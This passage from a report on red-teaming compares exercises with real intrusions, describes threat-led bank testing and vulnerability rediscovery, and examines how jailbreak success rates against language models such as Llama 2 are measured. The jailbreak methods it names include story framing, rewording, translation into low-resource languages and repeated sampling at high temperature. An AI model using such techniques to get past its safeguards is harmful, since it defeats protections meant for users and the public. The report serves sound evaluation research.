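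Both findings can be true, because a tool can rank high on both lists even if red teams use it much more often than attackers do. Red Canary also compares tools and threats, while Expel compares stages. Red Canary's correlation may also be overstated, because it classifies activity as a test only when the customer confirms it, and it expects that many tests went unconfirmed. Those tests would be counted as real attacks, making the two lists look more alike than they are. Expel also relies on customers to identify exercises, so the true differences could be larger than those it published.

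A government agency's comparison of exercises with intrusions would be a useful check on both companies, because an agency has no monitoring service to sell and may see both kinds of event. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a single red-team exercise of about three months at one critical infrastructure organisation, so it doesn't provide that comparison.

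### Should red teams copy the commonest attacks?

Shank and Nahorney advise red teams to use each method as often as attackers do. In the cloud, this means more discovery, more command and control, and less lateral movement and privilege escalation. On endpoints, it means less hunting for passwords and more persistence, evasion and exfiltration.

This would raise relevance, the share of findings that attackers would use, but it treats common attacks as more important than rare ones. Malware made up 63.9% of Expel's endpoint incidents, much of it spread by fake PDF editors and bogus error messages. Attacks aimed at a particular organisation or industry made up 1.2%. A company may reasonably hire a red team to imitate these targeted attacks, because criminals already test its defences against ordinary malware every week. The annual report describes cloud attacks as "Lower activity, higher risk",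 and calls one cloud weakness that red teams often probed "well worth the attention it receives".

Attack frequencies also go out of date. Expel (2026) later reported that supply chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that the victim installs, made up 9.7% of cloud incidents in May 2026, up from 3.3% in 2025 (about 5% excluding red-team exercises). A newly observed worm caused most of the rise. A team that had planned its work around the 2025 figures would have spent little time on such attacks.

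The stronger criticism from Expel's data is that red teams skipped some stages of an attack altogether. Even a determined, well-funded attacker has to stay in the network and get the data out. If exercises regularly leave out those stages, they can't find the weaknesses there, whichever attacker the team is imitating.

### Threat-led testing of banks

Financial regulators try to prevent this mismatch at the planning stage. In threat-led testing, specialists first study who is likely to attack a particular bank and how those attackers work, and a red team then imitates them. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) marked ten years of CBEST, its threat-led testing programme. The Dutch central bank (DNB) introduced Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming (TIBER-NL) in 2016, and the European Central Bank (ECB) based TIBER-EU on it in 2018.

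TIBER tests were voluntary at first. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made threat-led testing compulsory for important financial companies. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), the largest banks, which the ECB classes as significant, must go through a test at least every three years.

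The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure for testing banks. After the authority orders a test, the bank appoints a small control team to manage it. The bank keeps the test secret from the people who defend its network, so they aren't expecting it, unlike the guards at nuclear plants. The bank proposes which of its critical functions to test, and the authority approves the list.

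An outside intelligence firm then spends about four weeks studying the bank's exposed systems and its likely attackers, and proposes scenarios. The head of the control team picks at least three. At most one may be based on an imagined future threat rather than current intelligence. The red team attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, trying to reach agreed objectives known as flags. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a password or a piece of information, to help it reach the next stage. Afterwards the attackers and defenders replay the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan for repairs.

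Much of this addresses the problems that Shank and Nahorney describe. A team that must imitate a particular criminal group has less freedom to fall back on its usual tricks. Twelve weeks leave time for persistence and evasion, and leg-ups let the team test inner defences that it would otherwise never reach. (They also weaken the result, because a weakness found after a leg-up may be one that no attacker could have reached unaided.)

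Testers may not destroy equipment without authorisation or deliberately interrupt critical functions, so the tests still largely exclude the damage a real attacker could do. Outside testers must normally supply at least five references from earlier jobs, which gives them a reason to keep clients happy. The bank chooses among the scenarios partly on feasibility, which gives it some room to avoid an awkward one, although the authority must approve its choice.

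The intelligence is also incomplete, because it comes largely from attacks that somebody noticed, as Expel's data do. A red team that follows it closely will miss methods that have so far gone undetected. The optional scenario about a future threat partly addresses this.

### Whether threat-led tests find more of what attackers use

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests, in which red teams most often imitated state-backed hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. It counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were mundane. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders, and some helpdesks helped callers with little or no identity check. Some firms had not installed security updates, or had not separated their critical systems from the rest of the network.

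The methods that the Bank of England describes include persistence, which was absent from red-team activity in Expel's endpoint data, and defence evasion, which was rarer there. The tests also exposed weaknesses in firms' ability to detect exfiltration. This suggests, but does not establish, that threat-led tests cover more of an intrusion than ordinary exercises do, because the Bank of England took its figures from tests and Expel took its from alerts. Banks may also buy better red teams than most companies. The 469 is a count of successes, with no figure for failed attempts or for methods that nobody tried.

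There is some evidence that the findings are relevant to real attacks. In the same publication, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares the weaknesses with the methods of known attackers. It notes, for example, that the criminal group Scattered Spider has talked helpdesk staff into resetting passwords, so real attackers would use a weak helpdesk. But the test scenarios are based on intelligence about real attackers, so some resemblance is expected, and the comparison can't be used to identify weaknesses the tests missed.

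Central banks are confident that the method works. The Bank of England calls CBEST "highly effective", and DNB says that the ECB adopted the Dutch scheme because of its "proven effectiveness". In *Tales from the Trenches*, an undated set of slides, TIBER-NL's head of threat intelligence, Branderhorst, counts more than 40 tests and says that participating institutions recognised their added value. Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank, says that companies become more resilient by learning from the tests. These assessments all come from the organisers, and a bank can find a test valuable without knowing which weaknesses the test missed. The Bank of England's 2025 report doesn't compare the tests' findings with real intrusions at the same firms.

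There is better evidence that supervision changes behaviour, but it concerns investment in security. *Disciplining digital risk* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses the ECB's cyber stress tests to argue that scrutiny by supervisors can reduce underinvestment. More spending probably helps, but the paper doesn't show whether red teams look for the weaknesses that attackers use.

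Outsiders can't easily check whether red teams find the weaknesses that real intruders use, because the test results are confidential. Under DNB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report* (2026), a template for reporting results, a bank can share its summary with its own staff, the authority and any other official test teams involved. An authority that held both a bank's test reports and its later incident reports could check whether intruders had used weaknesses that the red team missed. It could also compare the findings of scenarios based on current intelligence with those of the optional scenario about a future threat, which would at least show whether the intelligence leads red teams to different weaknesses. The Bank of England advises firms to change testing companies between tests because a new team brings different methods, which implies that any one team misses weaknesses that another could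 find.

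## How often independent searchers find the same weakness

If two competent teams search the same system and find different weaknesses, each has missed whatever only the other found, and an attacker may find a different set again. The overlap between independent searchers' findings therefore gives a rough idea of a red team's coverage, which is the share of the weaknesses used by attackers that the team finds. Software developers are more open about their findings than banks are, and their records often show two people reporting the same flaw.

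### Flaws that more than one person reports

Security researchers use the term "rediscovery" for two parties independently finding the same flaw. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for a little over two years until Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected records of serious flaws in four pieces of software and counted those that at least two parties had reported.

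| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The paper's first version, from July 2017, gave rates about three percentage points higher for both browsers. Some of the supposed duplicates in Chrome turned out to be one person reporting a flaw twice, or Google's automatic testing system reporting its own discovery again. In July, Herr and colleagues also suggested that up to a third of the unpatched flaws that attackers were caught using each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government was keeping secret. They dropped that estimate in October because nobody outside the government knows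 enough about the flaws it holds.

The revised rates are probably still too low. Once a developer has published a fix, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the records include only rediscoveries made between the first report and the fix. One person connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that this interval could be as short as seven days for open-source projects. The records are also incomplete. OpenSSL's list credits only Mehta with finding Heartbleed, so the best-known rediscovery is missing from the table.

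A more awkward problem is that the searchers may not be independent. When a well-known researcher publishes several flaws in one program, others search the same program. Herr and colleagues acknowledge this but have no way to correct for it.

### The stockpile that RAND studied

Ablon and Bogart (2017) found a much lower figure in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report. They had access to the private stockpile of a group of researchers they call BUSBY, which contained more than 200 exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system) collected between 2002 and 2016. All were for zero-days, which are flaws with no public fix. Ablon and Bogart found that other people discovered and made public 5.76% of the flaws in the median year, 0.87% in the median 90-day period, and about 40% over the whole 14 years.

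The two studies' results differ partly because they cover different flaws. The developers' records include any serious flaw that somebody reported, even if nobody could have used it in an attack, while BUSBY kept flaws that it had turned into working attacks. Ablon and Bogart think that people who build exploits for private use look for different flaws, and in different ways, than people who report flaws publicly. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program junk data until it crashes, often finds different flaws than a person does by hand.

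RAND's figure also depends on the method of calculation. Elsewhere in the report, Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit survives 6.9 years on average before someone outside BUSBY discovers and discloses the flaw. Their model assumes that the risk of discovery is the same every year. That implies a risk of about 13% a year, more than twice the report's headline figure of 5.76%. The two calculations use different subsets of the exploits, and the 5.76% is a median, which gives little weight to years in which many flaws became public at once. Still, 13% is within the range that Herr and colleagues found, so the studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

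In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average shelf life nearer to one year, well below the 6.9-year figure. The flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average, so Brown may have been describing a different part of the market.

For judging red teams, RAND's data are the more useful, because they start from something like an attacker's list. If BUSBY stands in for a capable attacker, everyone else who was looking for flaws, including the developers themselves, found about 40% of what it had, with up to 14 years to do it. A hired team with a few weeks would presumably find much less. (Some of the stockpile was only a few years old when the study ended, so the eventual share may be higher.)

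BUSBY is only one group, however, and nobody knows how typical it is. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also points out that RAND measured how often flaws become public, whereas critics of government secrecy mostly worry about hostile agencies finding flaws and keeping them secret. A leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency gives limited evidence of this. Herr and colleagues report that somebody else was already using one of the five serious flaws in the leak before the tools were leaked, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from that one-in-five figure.

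Both datasets end by 2017, before language models could do much of the searching for flaws. Herr and colleagues argue that attackers are more likely to have a tool if anyone can get it, which makes rediscovery more likely. If attackers and defenders run similar AI models over the same code, they should therefore find more of the same flaws, at least among those the models find easily. That would help red teams mainly against attackers who rely on such models.

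### Estimating what both teams missed

Ecologists can estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. For example, they net some of the fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and net again later. If 30% of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about 30% of all the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, can also be applied to weaknesses in AI systems.

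Suppose Team A finds 20 weaknesses in a system, Team B finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. Team B found 6 of Team A's 20, or 30%. If its 15 are also 30% of all the weaknesses in the system, the total is 50.

- Estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50
- Found by at least one team = 20 + 15 − 6 = 29
- Found by neither = 50 − 29 = 21

Now suppose 12 weaknesses appear on both lists. The estimated total falls to 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25. Together the teams have found 23 of these, leaving only 2. The system's owner will be tempted to fix the 23 and stop testing.

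But two teams with the same habits produce the same numbers. Suppose the system has 50 weaknesses, 25 in a company's website and 25 in the way its helpdesk deals with callers. Both teams took the same courses, and both look only at the website. Team A finds 20 of the website's weaknesses and Team B finds 15. Even if neither team influences the other, we would expect them to have 20 × 15 ÷ 25 = 12 in common. The formula then gives a total of 25, which is the number of weaknesses in the website alone. Both teams have missed 27 weaknesses, including all 25 in the helpdesk, which anyone with a telephone could exploit.

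The owner can't tell from the overlap alone whether the system has few weaknesses left to find or the teams are too alike. Ablon and Bogart similarly argue that researchers who use the same techniques may often find the same software flaws, even deeply buried ones. It helps to check where the findings are, because if all 23 are in the website, the estimate applies only to the website.

The formula overestimates the total when the teams search in different places. If Team A concentrates on the website and Team B on the helpdesk, they might have only 2 findings in common, and the formula would give a total of 150. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it wastes money if the owner keeps paying people to look for weaknesses that don't exist.

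Even teams with no habits in common tend to find the same easy weaknesses, which also makes the estimate too low. The browser records suggest that this effect is large. If every serious flaw in Chrome had been equally likely to be reported again, and those reports had come at random, about 6% of the rediscovered flaws would have had three or more reports. According to Herr and colleagues, the real share was about 20%. For Firefox it was around 30%, compared with about 7% expected by chance. Some of the excess may come from flaws that stayed unfixed for longer, leaving more time for reports, or from researchers following one another, but much of it is probably because some flaws are easier to find. Rediscovery also seems to vary with severity. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty schemes, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% of those in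 the next tier down.

The numbers in a typical red-team report are also small enough for luck to affect the estimate. In the first example, two fewer shared findings would raise the estimate from 50 to 75, and two more would lower it to about 38. With AI models, the estimate also depends on whether the analyst counts differently worded jailbreaks as one weakness or several.

High overlap between two teams' findings is weak evidence that little remains to be found. Low overlap is more informative, because if two teams with similar training and tools still find mostly different weaknesses, there are probably many that neither has found.

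### Thinking like the enemy

A red team could counter its shared habits by setting them aside and thinking like the attacker, as people who commission red teams often ask. Experiments on predicting what people will do in conflicts suggest that this is hard, even for someone with experience.

Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested the advice to stand in the other person's shoes. They gave descriptions of nine conflicts to 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and to 103 second-year organisational behaviour students. The participants had to consider how each party would see the situation and then predict what it would decide. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for guessing.

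Acting out the conflict worked much better. When groups of novices took the roles of the parties and dealt with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

An earlier example of such a test is *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005). Green took eight real conflicts, disguised the names and gave participants a list of possible decisions to choose from. In one, based on a 1975 dispute, Syria has dammed the Euphrates and is filling the reservoir, less water is flowing into Iraq, and both armies are massing at the border. Participants had to predict whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. Students who only thought about the conflict chose correctly 51% of the time, experts in game theory 75%, and students who role-played the parties 90%.

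That was the game theorists' best result. Averaged over the eight conflicts, they were right 31% of the time, the same as students using their own judgement, while role players were right 62% of the time. Game theorists with less than five years of experience did slightly better than the rest. Green also asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics and police educators, how accurate they expected each method to be. Their median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role players.

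A third approach was between the other two in accuracy. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who worked systematically from similar past conflicts were right 45% of the time. Threat-led testing of banks resembles this approach, since its scenarios start from what known criminal groups have done.

Eight or nine conflicts are a small sample, and Green and Armstrong contributed to most of this research, so it would be good for others to repeat it. Role playing also fails sometimes. In a dispute between Dutch artists and their government, the role players were right only 29% of the time, though the game theorists were right only 6% of the time.

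### How far a conflict decision resembles an attack plan

In both cases, someone has to predict what an opponent with different aims will do. A red team that bases its plan on a discussion of what a criminal would target relies on much the same skill that failed in these experiments, so its members' experience is a poor reason to trust the plan.

Participants in the experiments, however, chose from a short list that included the right answer. A red team has no list of the plans an attacker might be considering, so guessing the right one would be far harder than the 28% suggests. But a red team can try twenty plans rather than just one and see which work, whereas Green's game theorists couldn't test whether Iraq would bomb the dam.

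The opponents also differ. The parties to the conflicts were known, and their aims were mostly public. Many of the decisions came out of bargaining, which may be why having people bargain helped. An attacker usually plans alone and in secret, and a company may face hundreds of attackers who want different things. For these reasons, the accuracy figures can't be used to estimate any red team's coverage.

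The advantage of acting out a conflict may carry over better. Role players have to respond to what the other side does, which someone thinking alone can easily fail to imagine. A red team gets some of this benefit if it attacks a live system whose defenders are free to react, but loses it if the organisers script the exercise. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises matching the exercise to the real situation in key respects and choosing players somewhat like the people they represent, though his limited evidence suggested that the choice of players was not critical. If so, a red team can imitate criminals well without recruiting former ones.

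Role playing seems most promising for predicting the human choices in an attack, such as which part of a bank a gang would target and when it would give up and try another bank. It seems unlikely to reveal the software flaw that lets the gang in. The team still has to search for that flaw, and it will do better if its members search in different ways.

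## What counts as a successful attack on an AI model

A team can prove it has found a flaw in a web browser by making the browser run the team's own program. With a language model, somebody has to read the response and decide whether the attack worked. Suppose a reader tries to make a publisher's chatbot reveal the murderer in a novel. The chatbot might refuse, name the murderer, drop a heavy hint, or confidently name an innocent character. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the hint counts, and a careless reviewer might count the wrong name as a success.

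Testers usually combine these decisions into an attack success rate and use it to argue that one model is safer than another or that a repair has worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rates often can't support these conclusions, because testers are comparing different quantities or measuring them badly.

### The quantity sought and the rate observed

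Chouldechova and colleagues use the analogy of a drug trial. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of those on the old one. These rates are for the people in the trial, but a doctor deciding what to prescribe wants to know the survival rate among all the patients who might take the drug, which the trial only estimates.

An observed attack success rate is the share of responses to a particular set of requests that one judge counted as successful attacks. Testers use it to estimate how likely that kind of attack is to succeed in general. Chouldechova and colleagues define this probability using a threat model made up of success criteria, a distribution of goals, and conditions.

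The success criteria are the rule for deciding whether a response counts as the behaviour the tester is worried about. For the chatbot, a response might count if it names the true murderer. The rule is an ideal, like the verdict of an expert who never misreads the policy, and the judge in an actual test only approximates it. The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how often they want it, and the tester's list of requests is a sample from it. The conditions are the attackers' access, knowledge, resources and constraints, such as having two hours at the public chat window.

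Two attack success rates are worth comparing only if the underlying quantities are comparable (conceptual coherence) and the observed rates measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail the first requirement, however many patients took part. A tester who defined unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" would fail the second, because even a perfect count of those responses wouldn't measure safety.

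The distribution of goals is the hardest part to get right when predicting real attacks, because nobody knows what future attackers will ask for. Most testers give every request on their list equal weight, which is a guess about what attackers will want. If the chatbot protects the endings of nine old novels but gives away the ending of the new one, its failure rate on a list of all ten is 10%, even if nearly everyone asks about the new one and gets the answer.

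### How repeated tries change the rate

Despite its name, an attack success rate usually counts requests, and testers often count a request as a success if any one of several tries works. The rate then depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

Two AI systems can have the same 10% attack success rate on single attempts but differ when an attacker keeps trying. In system A, every request has a 10% chance of succeeding on each try. In system B, one request in ten always succeeds and the others never do. A tester who tries each request once can't tell the two apart. After 20 tries per request, the share that have succeeded at least once is about 88% for A (1 − 0.9^20) but still 10% for B. An attacker who wants one particular answer and is willing to ask 20 times will probably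 get it from A, but can get it from B only if the request is one of the 10% that always succeed.

Mixing up these counts has affected published results. Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreak, which varies the settings a model uses to choose its words, with an established method that computes a string of characters to add to the request. Their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and the established method on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the jailbreak had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the established method had only one. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

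Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same 100 harmful requests on two versions of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. They collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings, and later added two settings with a higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. On the larger version, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

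This is because a higher temperature made success less likely for many requests but raised the chance for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, making the model less like system B and more like system A. A request with a 2% chance of succeeding per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries. The settings therefore mattered mainly because the testers tried each request so many times, though on the smaller version the success rate for a single response also rose noticeably with temperature.

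Simply repeating a plain request can work almost as well as using an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods with plain requests, but they allowed about 50 tries for each method and only one for the plain requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries as well, at a very high temperature, 83% of them succeeded on the smaller Llama 2. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they cast doubt on how much most of those jailbreaks added.

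Repeated tries can succeed without a high temperature. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain requests to the same small Llama 2 at the default temperature of a popular program for running such models. None succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries each, their strictest judge counted half of the requests as successes, while one of the researchers, reading informally, put the figure at about 42%. A single refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model will keep refusing. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found similar variation within ten responses to each prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the judge gave one response the lowest possible score and another the highest.

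Changing the number of responses allowed can also reverse how two attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues compared a jailbreak that wraps the request in a story with one that repeatedly rewords it. The story method succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, and the rewording method succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both had at most five responses, the story method succeeded on 66% and the rewording method on 16%. The change also reduced the rewording method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

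Testers can avoid some of this confusion by reporting a success rate for each attack. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, repeated each of 384 attacks 50 times against a simulated application. Many attacks almost never worked, while others worked relatively often. Two sets of attacks can have the same average even if one contains a few reliable attacks and the other contains hundreds of long shots. An attacker would much rather have the reliable ones. (The same model, GPT-4o, wrote the attacks, played the target and judged the results, so the exact rates deserve some caution.)

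The success rate is also ambiguous when testers use several methods. Suppose there are ten jailbreaks and ten requests, and each jailbreak works on a different request. The success rate is 100% if a request counts whenever any jailbreak works on it, but 10% if the tester reports the best single jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using "Top-1" for both measures. A test that requires a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across most or all of the forbidden requests, is much closer to the second, stricter measure.

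### Requests that break no rule

The list of requests can also make a model look worse than it is. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% succeeded on the first try without any jailbreak, and in some categories more than 80% did.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One in the adult category asked for tips on using dating apps. They judged that fully answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly acceptable in two. Several asked whether the model could write campaign material, so a model that replied by asking for details of the campaign had not broken any rule. Yet Chu and colleagues had cited a success rate above 80% in this category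 as evidence that OpenAI's models failed to enforce the company's policy.

Such findings have low relevance because an attacker gains nothing from them. They also make comparisons between categories unreliable. A model may appear more vulnerable to political misuse than to fraud only because somebody wrote easier political requests.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Even with a good list of requests, the judge will sometimes be wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises. Its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts:

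observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that 2% of attacks really succeed and the judge recognises 90% of those successes. The table shows the effect of two false-positive rates, with results given as percentages of all attacks.

| | False-positive rate of 5% | False-positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 1.8% | 1.8% |
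| Failures that it counts as successes | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Observed rate | 6.7% | 2.8% |

When the true success rate is 2% and the judge's false-positive rate is 5%, the observed rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true one, and nearly three quarters of the reported successes are mistakes. The problem gets worse as a model's defences improve, because the judge has more failed attacks to misread as successes. False positives also hide progress, since halving the true rate to 1% lowers the observed rate only to about 5.9%.

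A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

When successful attacks are rare, correcting the measured success rate for false positives is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the tester assumes 4% when the true rate is 5%, the corrected success rate comes out at about 3.1% instead of 2%.

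A judge's error rates also vary from one model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which attacks on two models succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on one model and raises more false alarms on the other. In real tests, Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In another of their comparisons, which model looked safer depended on the judge. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

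A judge's false positives add up over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 tries each, even if every attack had failed. The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, but it shows why testers need to check a judge on the whole procedure as well as on single responses.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared three judges across eight kinds of jailbreak and three small models. Their results differed sharply for an attack that translates requests into languages with little text online. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 62.7%, and a language model following a detailed scoring guide gave 2.7%. The attack ranked first among the eight under two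 judges and last under the third.

For one model, the researchers read the 50 final responses that the classifier's selection process had picked. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counted these as successes because the model hadn't refused, even though the attacker gained nothing from them.

The judge that gives the lowest success rate isn't necessarily the most reliable. The classifier gave the story jailbreak a success rate of 0%, while the language model gave it 37%. Nobody had checked the language model against human labels in this setting, so the study doesn't establish which judge is right.

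### How far to trust a model as judge

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that existing automated judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human reviewers' ratings. One reason was that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable, so it complied but gave poor answers.

Its alternative, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal a score of zero. A judge rates any other response from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and how convincing it is, and a formula rescales the result to between 0 and 1:

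score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

A response with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625, which is a success because Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5. The scoring guide filters out empty responses well, but it may give a high score to a response that is specific and convincing but wrong, such as one that names the wrong murderer and invents a detailed motive.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six such judges on two sets of responses that people had already labelled, with mixed results. The best, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second, and judges that relied on a single overall verdict generally did worse.

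High accuracy can be misleading here. One of the single-verdict judges was right about 85.5% of the responses in the second set, but only 64.7% of the responses it called successes were successes. Only 73 of the set's 330 responses were successes, so a judge that called every response a failure would have been right 78% of the time.

Both sets were in English and fairly small, and each came from researchers who had also developed one of the six judges. JADES did best even on the set from a competitor's developers, so favouritism probably doesn't explain its lead. But its false-positive rates are close to the 5% in the example above. If it had the same rates on a model that attackers rarely break, most of the reported successes would be false. The rates might be lower, since a well-defended model would mostly give flat refusals that are easy to recognise.

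*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to test four widely used judges, and found that they did little better than chance at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. This is a much worse result than Mu's, but the responses were also much harder to judge. People labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already called harmful, which removed nearly all the obvious refusals. The result therefore doesn't measure how often these judges are wrong about ordinary responses.

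An automated attack that keeps trying until a judge reports success will tend to select responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes. In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations of a request appeared to be the most successful. It dropped to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that humans also considered harmful. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed.

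Having several judges vote has limited benefit because they can make the same mistakes, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on some kinds of request but still usually disagreed with the human labels. Collecting several apparent successes for each request, instead of stopping at the first, was more useful because it raised the chance that at least one was real.

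*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found that an attack's reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack, and proposes replacing the judge's single verdict with a series of simpler tasks. The method prioritises avoiding false positives, even if it overlooks some working jailbreaks. That is a reasonable trade-off for ranking attack methods. It is a poor one for a red team that wants to find as many weaknesses as possible, because a person can review and discard a false alarm, but nobody is likely to look again at a response the judge has dismissed.

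### Time, cost and usefulness to the attacker

A success rate also doesn't show how much effort an attack took. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures how many strategies a tester must try before one works. It uses the mathematics that medical researchers apply to survival times, with the first jailbreak in place of death. A curve shows the probability that the tester has found a jailbreak after each number of strategies, and the area under it is larger when jailbreaks come earlier. Suppose testers can jailbreak each of two systems on 60% of requests within ten strategies. If the first system usually fails at the first strategy and the second at the ninth, the success rates are equal but the area is much larger for the first system.

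The measure depends on the order in which the tester tries the strategies, but a real attacker who has read about the tester's ninth strategy on a forum will start with that one.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures an attacker's effort as the dollar cost of finding a reliable jailbreak. The estimate is roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of candidate jailbreaks an attacker tries before finding a reliable one, times the number of attempts needed to test each candidate. At $0.20 an attempt, with 50 candidates and 100 attempts on each, the cost would be $1,000. The leaderboard would rate that safeguard as moderate, since its threshold for weak is below $500 and its threshold for strong is above $5,000. It also discounts jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do.

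A dollar cost is easier to relate to real attackers than a percentage. A bored teenager probably won't spend $5,000 on a jailbreak, but a criminal gang might. However, the estimate assumes the attacker tries the evaluator's own collection of jailbreaks one at a time. An attacker with a better idea would pay less, and one who copies a published jailbreak would pay almost nothing.

Severity needs a separate measure, because a model that complies with 10% of requests for insulting poems may be less dangerous than one that complies with 1% of requests for help with serious crimes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting severity separately from how fully the model complied. They also cite work that accounts for how likely someone is to carry out the harmful act and assumes that more expensive acts are less likely.

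What makes a response useful to an attacker depends on the kind of harm. A threatening letter is harmful as written, but instructions have to be correct and complete enough to follow. Studies differ in how useful a response must be to count as a successful attack. Human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted instructions as harmful even if they would fail in practice, as long as the model had shown willingness to help. StrongREJECT also grades whether the answer is specific and convincing, but it doesn't require anyone to check that the instructions work.

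A developer who wants to know whether safety training held is better off measuring how often the model complies with harmful requests. The usefulness of the answers is a better predictor of what attackers will do, since they have little reason to repeat an attack that yields nonsense. A jailbreak that produces useless answers could still be a warning, because the same method might get useful ones from a more capable model.

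### What an attack specification must state

Readers can compare two results only if they can see what each tester did. The table combines the recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues with the longer list from Nguyen and colleagues.

| Item | What the specification must state |
|---|---|
| Success | The written rule and any score threshold; whether success means no refusal, useful help or a completed task |
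| Requests | The full list, how the testers chose it, and which rule each request would break |
| Target | The model's version, its hidden instructions, and settings such as temperature |
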